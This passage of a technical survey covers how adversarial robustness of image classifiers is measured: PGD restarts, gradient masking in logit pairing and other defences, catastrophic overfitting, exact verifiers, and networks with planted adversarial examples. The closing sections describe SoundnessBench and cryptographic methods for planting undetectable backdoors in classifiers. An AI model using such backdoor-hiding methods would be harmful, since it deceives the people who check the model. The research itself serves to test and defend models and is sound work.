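Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing provided almost no robustness. The strongest attack fooled both networks on about 95% of the images, while the default attack left them with accuracies of 62.4% and 70.6%. With adversarial training on all images, accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 88.0%.

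Mosbach and colleagues also plotted histograms of the final losses of 10,000 restarts around single images for the clean logit pairing network. They marked a loss of 2.30, above which the network's label must be wrong. On some images, only runs from favourable starting points exceeded this loss, whereas the 2017 histograms had no outliers in 100,000 restarts. Mosbach and colleagues published histograms for only about 20 images, and none for the adversarially trained networks in the same study.

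The histograms are needed because the accuracies don't show how rare the successful starts are. On the logit squeezing network, one tuned run found 64% of the adversarial examples that 10,000 runs found. If each run had a 64% chance of succeeding on every vulnerable image, ten restarts would have been enough to find nearly all of them.

The accuracies also overstate how reliable a single run is on the adversarially trained network, where one tuned run found only 57% of the adversarial examples that 10,000 runs found. The extra runs changed the accuracy little because only about 11% of the images had a known adversarial example, compared with 94% under logit squeezing. Many of the missed images were probably borderline cases, where even a small spread in loss can decide the label.

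The effect of pairing is harder to judge when it is combined with adversarial training. When all training images were adversarial, the pairing penalty raised accuracy under the default attack from 95.2% to 96.6%, but lowered it under the strongest attack from 88.0% to 85.7%. When half were adversarial, pairing raised accuracy under every attack, by 1.7 points under the strongest. Each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point, so these differences are weak evidence either way.

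A distorted loss surface does not prove that a network is vulnerable. The network trained with adversarial logit pairing on otherwise clean images often had a local maximum at the original image, yet it kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack. Mosbach and his co-authors leave open whether the network is really robust or even 10,000 restarts were too few.

### Larger steps and more starts

Tuning the attack's step settings and adding restarts lowered accuracy by similar amounts on the two vulnerable networks. On the logit squeezing network, tuning lowered accuracy by 31.6 percentage points, and restarts lowered it by another 34.0. With clean logit pairing, the drops were 33.3 and 25.0 points. On the network trained on all adversarial images, they were 2.5 and 4.7 points.

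The default attack likely fails because its steps are too small to jump over small bumps in the loss. If the bumps are 0.05 apart, for example, a step of 0.01 leaves a pixel near the closest one, while the tuned attack's step of 0.196 passes about four. The default attack also can't move a pixel across the whole box, which the tuned attack can do in four steps. That can't be the main reason it fails, though, because the same limit weakened it by only 2.5 points on the adversarially trained network.

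The tuned attack changed both the size and the number of steps, so the table can't separate their effects. Mosbach and colleagues also tested combinations of the two settings with a single start, and found that one with more and larger steps worked better than the default. They did not report results for 10,000 restarts with the default settings, so it's unclear whether restarts alone would have exposed the two networks. Their strongest attack needed two million gradient steps per image, 50,000 times as many as the default.

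### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On larger pictures, the number and size of the steps mattered much more than restarts. The team used a perturbation limit of ε = 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The default attack took 10 steps of 2/255. The tuned attack took 400 steps of 4/255, from one start and then from 100. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the attack targeted a random wrong label, and the table shows how often the network still predicted the correct label.

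| Training | CIFAR-10: default | Tuned | Tuned, 100 starts | Tiny ImageNet: default | Tuned | Tuned, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% | 17.2% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
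| Adversarial logit pairing, Google's network | – | – | – | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half adversarial images | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial images, with pairing | 21.8% | 11.5% | 10.5% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| All adversarial images | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| All adversarial images, with pairing | 19.0% | 8.1% | 6.4% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

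The default attack gave the wrong ranking of the CIFAR-10 networks. Under it, logit squeezing looked the most robust, with 27.0% accuracy, but the strongest attack reduced that to 1.7%, below every network trained with adversarial examples. On Tiny ImageNet, the network Google released fell from first place to well below the adversarially trained ones.

Running the attack for more steps was enough to break adversarial logit pairing on full-size ImageNet. Kannan and her co-authors had reported 27.9% accuracy at ε = 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without pairing, but their attacks took at most ten steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. When any wrong label counted as a success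 for the attack, accuracy was 0.1%.

They reported no restarts. Their plots show that the loss near the image is sometimes bumpier and lower than on an ordinary network, and the attack needed more steps to converge. So PGD was slow on this network but did not need a rare starting point. The Google team acknowledged the result but said its own figures came from other, unreleased networks.

Engstrom and colleagues also objected that the defence trained on attacks aimed at particular labels, which don't maximise the loss of the true class. Mosbach and colleagues see their results as support for training on attacks that accept any wrong label, but the results are mixed. On Tiny ImageNet, when half the training images were adversarial, such training raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 17.9%. When all were adversarial, it lowered accuracy from 16.3% to 12.5%, and the network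 classified only 19.6% of unattacked images correctly.

### Gradient masking

Logit pairing is one example of gradient masking, in which gradients mislead the attack even though adversarial examples exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven masked their gradients by design. Some contained operations with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and others ran so many computations in a row that the gradient vanished or exploded. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

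Adversarial training was one of the other two. Their attacks left the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at 47% accuracy, in line with the original claim, and they found no sign of masking. The logit pairing networks have ordinary gradients too, so nothing in their design reveals the misleading loss surface they acquired during training.

In some masked networks, the gradient is of little use from any starting point. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, replaces ReLUs with a rule that keeps only the *k* largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept and make the output jump. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small perturbations at each step. With 100 steps, their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10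 network with this rule from 50.0% to 0.16%, so the defence had made the network less robust than adversarial training alone.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step adversarial training can produce a network that resists FGSM but not PGD. It trains on FGSM examples, which take much less computation to generate than PGD examples, and it can work well for many epochs before it suddenly fails. Accuracy under FGSM then jumps, sometimes above the accuracy on clean images, while accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw an example on CIFAR-10, where the network suddenly lost gradient alignment.

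FGSM always jumps the full distance ε, so the network can lower its training loss there without lowering it closer to the image. Suppose that ε is 8 brightness levels and that the loss at a distance of $t$ levels along the FGSM direction is

$$0.1 + 0.2\,t\,(8-t).$$

FGSM moves to $t = 8$, where the loss is 0.1, the same as at the original image. PGD with steps of 2 first reaches $t = 2$, where the loss is 2.5. With ten classes, a loss that high means the predicted label is already wrong. The next step reaches the peak loss of 3.3 at $t = 4$.

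In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they attacked such a network with FGSM steps of different sizes. Accuracy fell sharply at a step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to resist perturbations of particular sizes.

Restarts would probably not reveal the problem, which is a discrepancy between FGSM and PGD. One run of PGD per image fooled Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network on the whole test set, so almost every start must succeed.

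Teymourian's team detects the collapse early with a measure called PertAlign. It is the cosine between the gradient at the random start, which the trainer uses to make the FGSM example, and the gradient at the finished example. Training computes nearly all of this anyway. For a small step of size α in direction $v$,

$$1 - \text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \cdot \frac{\left\| (Hv)_{\perp} \right\|^2}{\|g\|^2},$$

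where $g$ is the gradient, $H$ is the Hessian and ⊥ marks the part perpendicular to $g$. The measure therefore responds to changes in the gradient's direction. It can miss a change in length alone, as in the one-dimensional example, until the gradient reverses. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

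Their training method, SORA, uses the two gradients to estimate how far the next FGSM step should go. It takes shorter steps when the loss is more curved and draws a random step size for each pixel value. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Plain FGSM training reached 0.42%, and two other one-step methods designed to prevent the collapse reached 1.90% and 1.89%. On ImageNet-100, the two other methods reached 15.52% and 17.18%, close to SORA's 18.56%. A one-step method that works on one dataset may therefore collapse on another.

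### Diagnostics and when they mislead

Athalye's team listed five signs of gradient masking:

- One-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the gradients work better than attacks with it.
- An attack with no distance limit fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Raising the distance limit does not raise the success rate.

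The second sign appears on the logit pairing networks only when PGD is badly tuned. On MNIST, SPSA reduced the accuracy of logit squeezing to 54.1%, well below the 70.6% under default PGD. Tuned PGD reduced it further, to 39.0%, so the sign disappeared, even though a single run of tuned PGD still missed adversarial examples for a third of the images.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list may not cover every case, and later work provided a counterexample. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) tested a defence that had passed all five checks. The defence adds random noise to a network's weights, which raised accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60% on 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255. Averaging the gradient over 25 noise samples at each step lowered accuracy to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. Both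 attacks used five restarts, so restarts did not make up for the noisy gradient.

The last sign can be very informative when the perturbation limit is large. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. An attack can turn every image uniform grey within that limit, so a ten-class network can't classify more than 10% of a balanced test set correctly. Tramèr and colleagues' attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 5% at ε = 0.031.

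Other diagnostics examine individual runs. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six automatic checks:

| Check | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average within an l2 distance of 0.001 |
| Silent success | The run passes an adversarial example but ends at a point that isn't one |
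| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps contribute at least 1% of the total improvement in loss |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a substitute network but not the real one |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a distance limit |

One defence that combines several networks kept 48% accuracy under the original ten-step attack. The check for incomplete optimisation triggered on every image, and an attack with 100 steps lowered the accuracy to 0%. None of the checks triggered on an adversarially trained network with 48% accuracy. The silent success check revealed that PGD in several popular attack libraries, including CleverHans, wrongly returned the last point of a run instead of the best one. Mosbach and his co-authors had used an earlier version of CleverHans. If it had the same error, their attacks with large steps may have passed through some adversarial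 examples that were never counted.

The checks can also raise false alarms. Auto-PGD without a distance limit failed on 4 of 10 images for the Wide ResNet trained with extra unlabelled data, and Pintor and colleagues called that network's evaluation unreliable. But Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, fooled the same defence on every tested image with unlimited PGD, and stronger attacks within the usual limit have lowered its accuracy only slightly. So the failures probably came from Auto-PGD's settings. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no check triggers.

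Gomes measured how closely one-step and multi-step attacks agree, using the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations. The table shows some of his CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. The accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests he used about 200 images.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.064 |
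| FGSM training, after collapse | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.067 |
| FGSM training, no collapse | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% | 0.696 |
| PGD training | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.719 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% | 0.481 |

The cosine clearly separates the two FGSM-trained networks. But the ordinary network scores as low as the collapsed one, so a low cosine shows only that the loss is far from linear. It indicates masking only when accuracy under FGSM is also high.

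Feature Scatter, which trains on perturbations that scatter the network's internal features, is a harder case. PGD lowered its accuracy by only four points more than FGSM did, yet AutoAttack lowered it by another 28.5. The cosine of 0.481 was a partial sign of masking, since Gomes measured at least 0.65 on the published defences that he did not suspect of masking. A clearer sign was that doubling the distance limit ε lowered the accuracy under PGD only from 67.5% to 61.5%, compared with a drop from 59.0% to 33.0% for the Wide ResNet trained with extra data.

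Comparing restarts is useful when some succeed and others fail. If they all fail in the same way, their losses concentrate at a low value. Defensive distillation can cause this because it trains a network to give extremely confident outputs. If the true class's logit is 200 above every other, each wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point. A histogram of 100,000 restarts would show losses at or near zero.

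Pintor's team did not plot restarts for this defence, but their attacks show how misleading such a histogram would be. The original attack left the network with 95% accuracy, while an attack on the logits left it with 1%. Adversarially trained networks also have low and concentrated losses, so the histogram alone can't distinguish real robustness from a failed attack. The check for unavailable gradients catches distillation, but restarts can also reach similar losses when the gradients look normal. Uniform starts mostly did so when Tashiro and colleagues attacked a Feature Scatter network.

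## How far the best restart falls short of the true maximum

Each restart gives the loss that the attack reached from one starting point. Even if all the restarts reach similar losses, the loss could be higher somewhere that none of them reached. If many random restarts miss such a maximum, probably only a small fraction of starting points lead to it, but ruling it out requires a proof.

### What 100,000 restarts can rule out

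If none of $N$ restarts around an image reaches any of the better maxima, then with 95% confidence the basins of those maxima together fill less than about $3/N$ of the ball. For each of the 2017 histograms, this gives the 0.003% limit stated earlier.

A basin can be smaller than this and still be wide in almost every direction. Suppose the attack reaches a better maximum whenever 20 particular pixels of an MNIST image start in the right half of their allowed range, wherever the other 764 pixels start. The basin then fills 2^-20 of the starting region, about one part in a million, and a run of 100,000 restarts has a 91% chance of missing it. The table shows how quickly this chance changes with the number of such pixels.

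| Pixels that must start in the right half | Share of the ball | Chance that 100,000 restarts miss it | Restarts for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | Practically zero | 3,100 |
| 15 | 1 in 33,000 | 4.7% | 98,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 91% | 3.1 million |
| 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 99.99% | 3.2 billion |

Sampling is better suited to estimating how common adversarial examples are than to finding the maximum loss. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes measuring adversarial density, the share of points around an image that the network gets wrong, and estimates it with high statistical confidence. But adversarial examples can exist even when this density is very close to zero.

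### How a complete verifier works

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example in the ball or proves that there is none. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake built one in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) by translating the network into linear equations and inequalities in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. The l-infinity ball and the network's weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need these 0-or-1 variables.

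Suppose the input $x$ of a ReLU can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$ as the image moves around the ball. The output $y$ and a binary variable $a$ then satisfy

$$y \ge x, \quad y \ge 0, \quad y \le x - l(1-a), \quad y \le u\,a, \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $a$ is 0, the unit is off, and the second and fourth conditions force $y$ to be 0. If $a$ is 1, the unit is on, and the first and third force $y$ to equal $x$.

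The solver uses branch and bound to look for a point in the ball where some wrong logit is higher than the true one. It first solves an easier problem in which each $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation allows units to produce outputs that the real ones can't. With $l = -2$ and $u = 3$, for example, a unit with an input of 0 may output anything up to 1.2, while the real unit outputs 0. If even the relaxed network can't produce a wrong label, there is no adversarial example in the ball. Otherwise the solver picks a unit, sets its $a$ to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and repeats the test on both.

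An incomplete verifier relies on an approximation like this relaxation and does not keep splitting the problem until it reaches an answer. It is faster but leaves some robust images undecided. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that complete verifiers often show PGD-trained networks to be strongly robust, while common incomplete verifiers fail to certify some of the same images.

The solver compares logits, so it deals with the margin loss and not with cross-entropy. The two are closely related, though. If $M$ is the largest margin loss anywhere in the ball, the largest cross-entropy with ten classes must satisfy

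$$\ln\left(1 + e^{M}\right) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L \;\le\; \ln\left(1 + 9e^{M}\right).$$

The two limits differ by at most ln 9, or about 2.2. For an image with $M = -3$, they are 0.05 and 0.37. An exact solver could therefore show roughly how much loss the best restart missed. The published comparisons instead measure the smallest perturbation that changes the label, or count the images that have an adversarial example within a fixed ε.

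### Worst-case hardness and typical difficulty

If $k$ units can each be on or off within the ball, there are up to $2^k$ combinations. Katz and co-authors proved in 2017 that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) extended the result to the question of whether an l-infinity ball contains an adversarial example.

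Checking a proposed adversarial example takes only one run of the network. Finding one can be as hard as solving 3SAT, a standard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Marro and Lombardi show how to build a ReLU network that computes such a formula, so that changing the network's label means satisfying the formula. A gradient attack that found an adversarial example in polynomial time whenever one exists could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

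They also prove that finding weights that make a ReLU network robust on even a single image belongs to a class of problems that is probably harder still.

These are worst-case results. The proofs use networks designed to encode formulas and don't establish whether training would ever produce similar networks. Marro and Lombardi note that average-case results are very difficult to obtain except in special cases.

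The solving times that Tjeng and his co-authors report are a better guide to typical difficulty. One of their MNIST networks was a small convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss (certified training). At ε = 0.1, an average of 121 ReLUs could be either on or off, which allows more than 10^36 combinations. Yet for over 95% of the test digits the solver finished without splitting the problem, and it averaged 3.5 seconds per digit.

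A PGD-trained network with the same architecture was harder, with an average of 546 undecided units and 136 seconds of solver time per digit. At least half of the digits still needed no splitting, but the hardest 1% required over 20,000 linear programs each. The largest network had 107,496 ReLUs and was trained on CIFAR-10 with a certified method, and the solver hit its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. Difficulty therefore depends less on the number of ReLUs than on how many can switch within the ball, and the hard cases are a small share of the images.

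### The distance to the nearest adversarial example

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) made one of the first comparisons between a gradient attack and an exact solver in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They used an MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units and 97% accuracy, and trained a second version on PGD examples. For each of ten digits and each of the nine wrong labels, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. They then used the exact solver, Reluplex, to search for a smaller change, repeatedly halving the interval that could contain the minimum until it was narrower than 0.001.

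| Network | Cases the solver finished | Average l-infinity change, attack | Average proven minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| PGD-trained | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |

Carlini and his co-authors see this as support for the idea that first-order attacks are universal. The attack also estimated the defence's effect fairly well. On the 35 cases the solver finished for both networks, PGD training multiplied the proven minimum by 4.2, and the attack alone would have given a factor of 4.3. However, PGD training reduced the proven minimum in seven of these cases.

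The attack sometimes did much worse than its averages. In many cases, the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. Large failures also occurred together on the same image. For one image of a 9 on the PGD-trained network, the solver improved on the attack by 21% to 47%, depending on the target label. In the most extreme cases, the attack first followed the gradient away from the nearest adversarial example and towards a worse local optimum.

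Random steps before the descent did not help much, but after a small step toward the nearest adversarial example, the attack converged to it. A gradient method could therefore reach the better solution but rarely did from a random start, and a histogram of restarts can't show when this happens.

The results are limited evidence about the inner maximisation, because the attack minimised the size of the change, while PGD maximises the loss within a fixed limit. An attack that slightly overshoots the smallest adversarial change misses an adversarial example only if the limit falls between that minimum and the attack's result. If the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.27 and the attack overshoots by 12%, it finds one at 0.302. An evaluator using ε = 0.3 would wrongly call the image robust, but at ε = 0.31 the attack would succeed. The averages also leave out the cases that the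 solver could not finish, which may include many of the attack's failures.

Marro and Lombardi repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, using about 2,250 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, three small architectures and three training methods. For each image, they took the smallest distance found by six attacks, including PGD and Carlini-Wagner, plus random noise. They then computed the true minimum with Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. The distances from the attack pool were on average 4.1% larger than the true minimum on MNIST and 2.2% larger on CIFAR-10. On 98% of the CIFAR-10 images, the difference was smaller than one brightness level.

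More computation hardly improved these results. A faster version of the attack pool, which took about eight hours on one desktop computer, overshot the true distance by 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10. The errors were so regular that a linear formula could predict the true distance from the attack's distance almost perfectly.

This pool came closer to the minimum than the earlier attack, but its task was easier because any wrong label counted as a success. The networks had at most about 80,000 weights, and the CIFAR-10 networks classified no more than 56% of the unattacked images correctly. Marro and Lombardi excluded cases without an exact solution, which made up 12% of cases for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10.

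### Adversarial examples that PGD misses at a fixed ε

Tjeng and his co-authors compared their solver with PGD at a fixed distance limit, which is closer to the 2017 question. The table shows how often the networks gave a wrong label. The upper limit counts an image as vulnerable if the solver ran out of time on it. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed. It excludes images that the network misclassified without an attack and images that the solver could not decide.

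| Network and training | ε | No attack | PGD | Solver | Upper limit | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% | 11% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 10.68% | 18% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 25.79% | 21% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 48.98% | 43% |
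| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12% | 24.19% | 34% |
| MNIST, fully connected, PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 9.74% | 12% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, PGD | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% | 7.21% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84% | 50.20% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% | 77.60% | 18% |

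The networks in the first four rows share an architecture and training method, but each was trained for its own ε. The solver reached an answer for every digit. As ε grew from 0.1 to 0.4, the number of missed digits rose from 27 to 976 out of 10,000. A larger ball has more room for separate basins, and a linear approximation of the loss is less accurate across it.

Tjeng's team ran PGD from only one random start per image, so these figures overstate what a thorough attack would miss. Repeated attacks would surely find adversarial examples for some of the missed digits, as they did on the 2017 MNIST network. The low figure for the PGD-trained convolutional network is also uncertain, because the solver left 3% of the digits undecided. If all of these had adversarial examples, PGD would have missed half of the vulnerable digits.

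Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable digits by the distance to their nearest adversarial example. PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate dropped sharply on all four networks they examined as the distance approached ε.

Their explanation starts from the basins that lead to an adversarial example. The fraction of the ball that these basins cover is the success rate of a single run. If the nearest adversarial example is close to the image, a large part of the ball is likely to be adversarial, and the basins should be large too. If the nearest one is just inside the edge of the ball, only a small part of the ball is adversarial.

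A small adversarial region can still have a large basin, however. On a linear loss, every start leads to the best corner, even if only the tip of that corner is adversarial. The size of the region matters most when different starts lead to different maxima. A mediocre local maximum is often enough to change the label if the image's nearest adversarial example is well within the limit, but only the best maxima are enough if that example is near the limit. In the toy model with 784 independent pixels, where the global maximum is 862, almost every restart would succeed if the label changed at a loss of 780, but practically none would if it changed at 810.

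This also explains how an attack can come within a few percent of the smallest distance on most images and still miss a fifth of the vulnerable ones at a given ε, if many of those have their nearest adversarial examples just inside the limit. Robust training encourages this, because it pushes adversarial examples outwards but isn't designed to push them much beyond the ε it trains on. Tjeng and colleagues noticed that someone could exploit this by training a network to have many adversarial examples at distances just below ε, so that it looks robust under PGD.

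### Attacked and verified accuracy since 2025

Verifiers have become much faster. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the current programs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on each layer's outputs on a graphics processor and combines them with branch and bound. But for much of the field's history, verifiers have been unable to handle large networks. The survey *SoK* (2020) concluded that complete verifiers could evaluate defences only on small models.

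In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained seven-layer convolutional networks to imitate an adversarially trained network, with an added penalty on an upper bound of the worst-case loss. They measured how many images a network classified correctly under AutoAttack, and for how many of those images the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove the network robust.

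| Dataset | ε | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Verified accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |

The gap includes both vulnerable images that AutoAttack missed and robust images that the verifier couldn't prove robust in time, so it is an upper limit on the number of vulnerable images the attack missed. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 66 of 10,000 digits.

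Much of the remaining gap probably comes from robust images that the verifier could not prove robust. Melis and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255 with a competing method, which imitates the internal features of the adversarially trained network instead of its outputs. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.6 points higher than with their own method, but verified accuracy was 5.4 points lower. Since accuracy under AutoAttack was similar for both networks, it would be surprising if a gap of over ten points came mainly from the attack.

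These small gaps apply to networks trained to be easy to verify. The adversarially trained networks they learned to imitate had the same architecture and, in four of the five settings, higher accuracy under AutoAttack. Yet the verifier could not prove those networks robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this leaves a gap of about 42 points between attacked and verified accuracy, and nobody knows how much of it comes from adversarial examples that the attack missed. The 2017 histograms also came from adversarially trained networks. Exact results exist only for much smaller PGD-trained networks.

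### Networks with planted adversarial examples

A bug in a verifier's code can produce a false proof. The competition's organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. If two programs give different results, the one that reports an adversarial example has to produce it, so a false proof goes unnoticed if no program finds the adversarial example.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, created test cases with known answers by training networks to contain adversarial examples that attacks don't find. Each network learned 20 random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers, with random labels from two classes. For half of the inputs, Zhou and colleagues picked a point close to a random corner of the ball and trained the network to misclassify it. The training loss had two parts:

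- A margin loss made the wrong logit exceed the right one at the planted point, but aimed for a lead of no more than 0.01. Larger leads made the planted points easier to find.
- Adversarial training made the network classify everything else in the ball correctly. It used PGD with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, and also reused the perturbations from the previous 300 epochs so that the network did not forget them.

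They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with 1,000 restarts of PGD, each with 5,000 steps. All 260 planted points in the 26 networks were real adversarial examples, but for 206 of them, neither attack found any adversarial example in the same ball. In 22 networks, both attacks failed in this way for at least seven of the ten planted points.

The planted points lay extremely close to the decision boundary. In one convolutional network with ε = 0.5, the nearest correctly classified point was on average 0.00026 away. A box extending that far in every direction around a planted point would fill about 10^-82 of the 25-dimensional ball. The misclassified region may reach further in some directions, and its basin is probably larger than the region. But the basin probably fills less than 0.3% of the ball, since 1,000 restarts failed to reach it.

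These networks contain the kind of isolated maximum whose existence Mądry and colleagues left open in 2017. The loss at a planted point can be only slightly above the value at which the label changes. With two classes, that value is 0.69, and a lead of 0.01 for the wrong class gives a cross-entropy of about 0.70. The network classifies the surrounding points correctly, so their loss must be below 0.69, and the restarts would provide no evidence of the planted maximum.

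α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou each gave false proofs that some of these networks had no adversarial example in a ball that contained a planted one. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a shared software package that miscalculated the bounds for certain averaging layers. The developers have since corrected it. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown. Most of the other runs produced no false proof, but they often didn't find the planted point. None of the verifiers that could handle the vision transformers found any of their 20 planted points within the 100-second limit.

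The experiment proves that gradient attacks can miss isolated maxima even in small networks, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training creates them. The networks had thousands of units to memorise 20 random inputs, and their training objective favoured weights that made PGD miss specific points. The logit pairing networks are better evidence that misleading loss surfaces can arise without being deliberately built to contain hidden adversarial examples, although stronger gradient attacks did find adversarial examples for these networks.

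### Adversarial examples hidden by cryptography

SoundnessBench can show only that particular attacks failed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find certain planted adversarial examples. They imagine a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to slightly change any input so that the classifier gives a different output, but to anyone without the key, the classifier looks honestly trained.

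The first construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. The altered classifier changes its output if some of the least significant digits of the input form a valid signature for the rest. Anyone who finds an input on which the altered and original classifiers differ must have forged a signature. This hides the backdoor from people who can only query the classifier, but someone who reads the code would see the signature check.

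Their second type of construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and manipulates only the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and her co-authors show how to do this for two simple kinds of model:

| Model | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer on top of fixed random waves | Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case |
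| ReLU networks with one random hidden layer | Finding a large group of mutually connected points planted in a random network of connections is hard on average |

PGD is an efficient algorithm, so it can't behave noticeably differently on the altered model and an honestly trained one. Suppose a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers and a backdoor of this kind existed for it. PGD would then fail on the altered classifier just as it fails on the honestly trained one, even though every input to the altered classifier would have an adversarial example. A hundred thousand restarts, or any other number that an attacker could feasibly run, would not reveal the difference.

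The supposition matters because the two models in the table are not known to be robust. The construction hides the planted adversarial examples in a random ReLU network, but if the network is wide, an attacker can usually find other adversarial examples with a single gradient step.

NP-completeness implies only that hard cases exist. The cryptographic constructions also show how to produce them, but they require a designer who wants to hide a backdoor. These constructions don't limit a complete verifier, which may take exponential time. The backdoor would also be detectable if a training method produced networks that an efficient verifier could prove robust. A sound verifier would never certify a backdoored network as robust at the distance the backdoor needs, so the missing certificate would reveal it.

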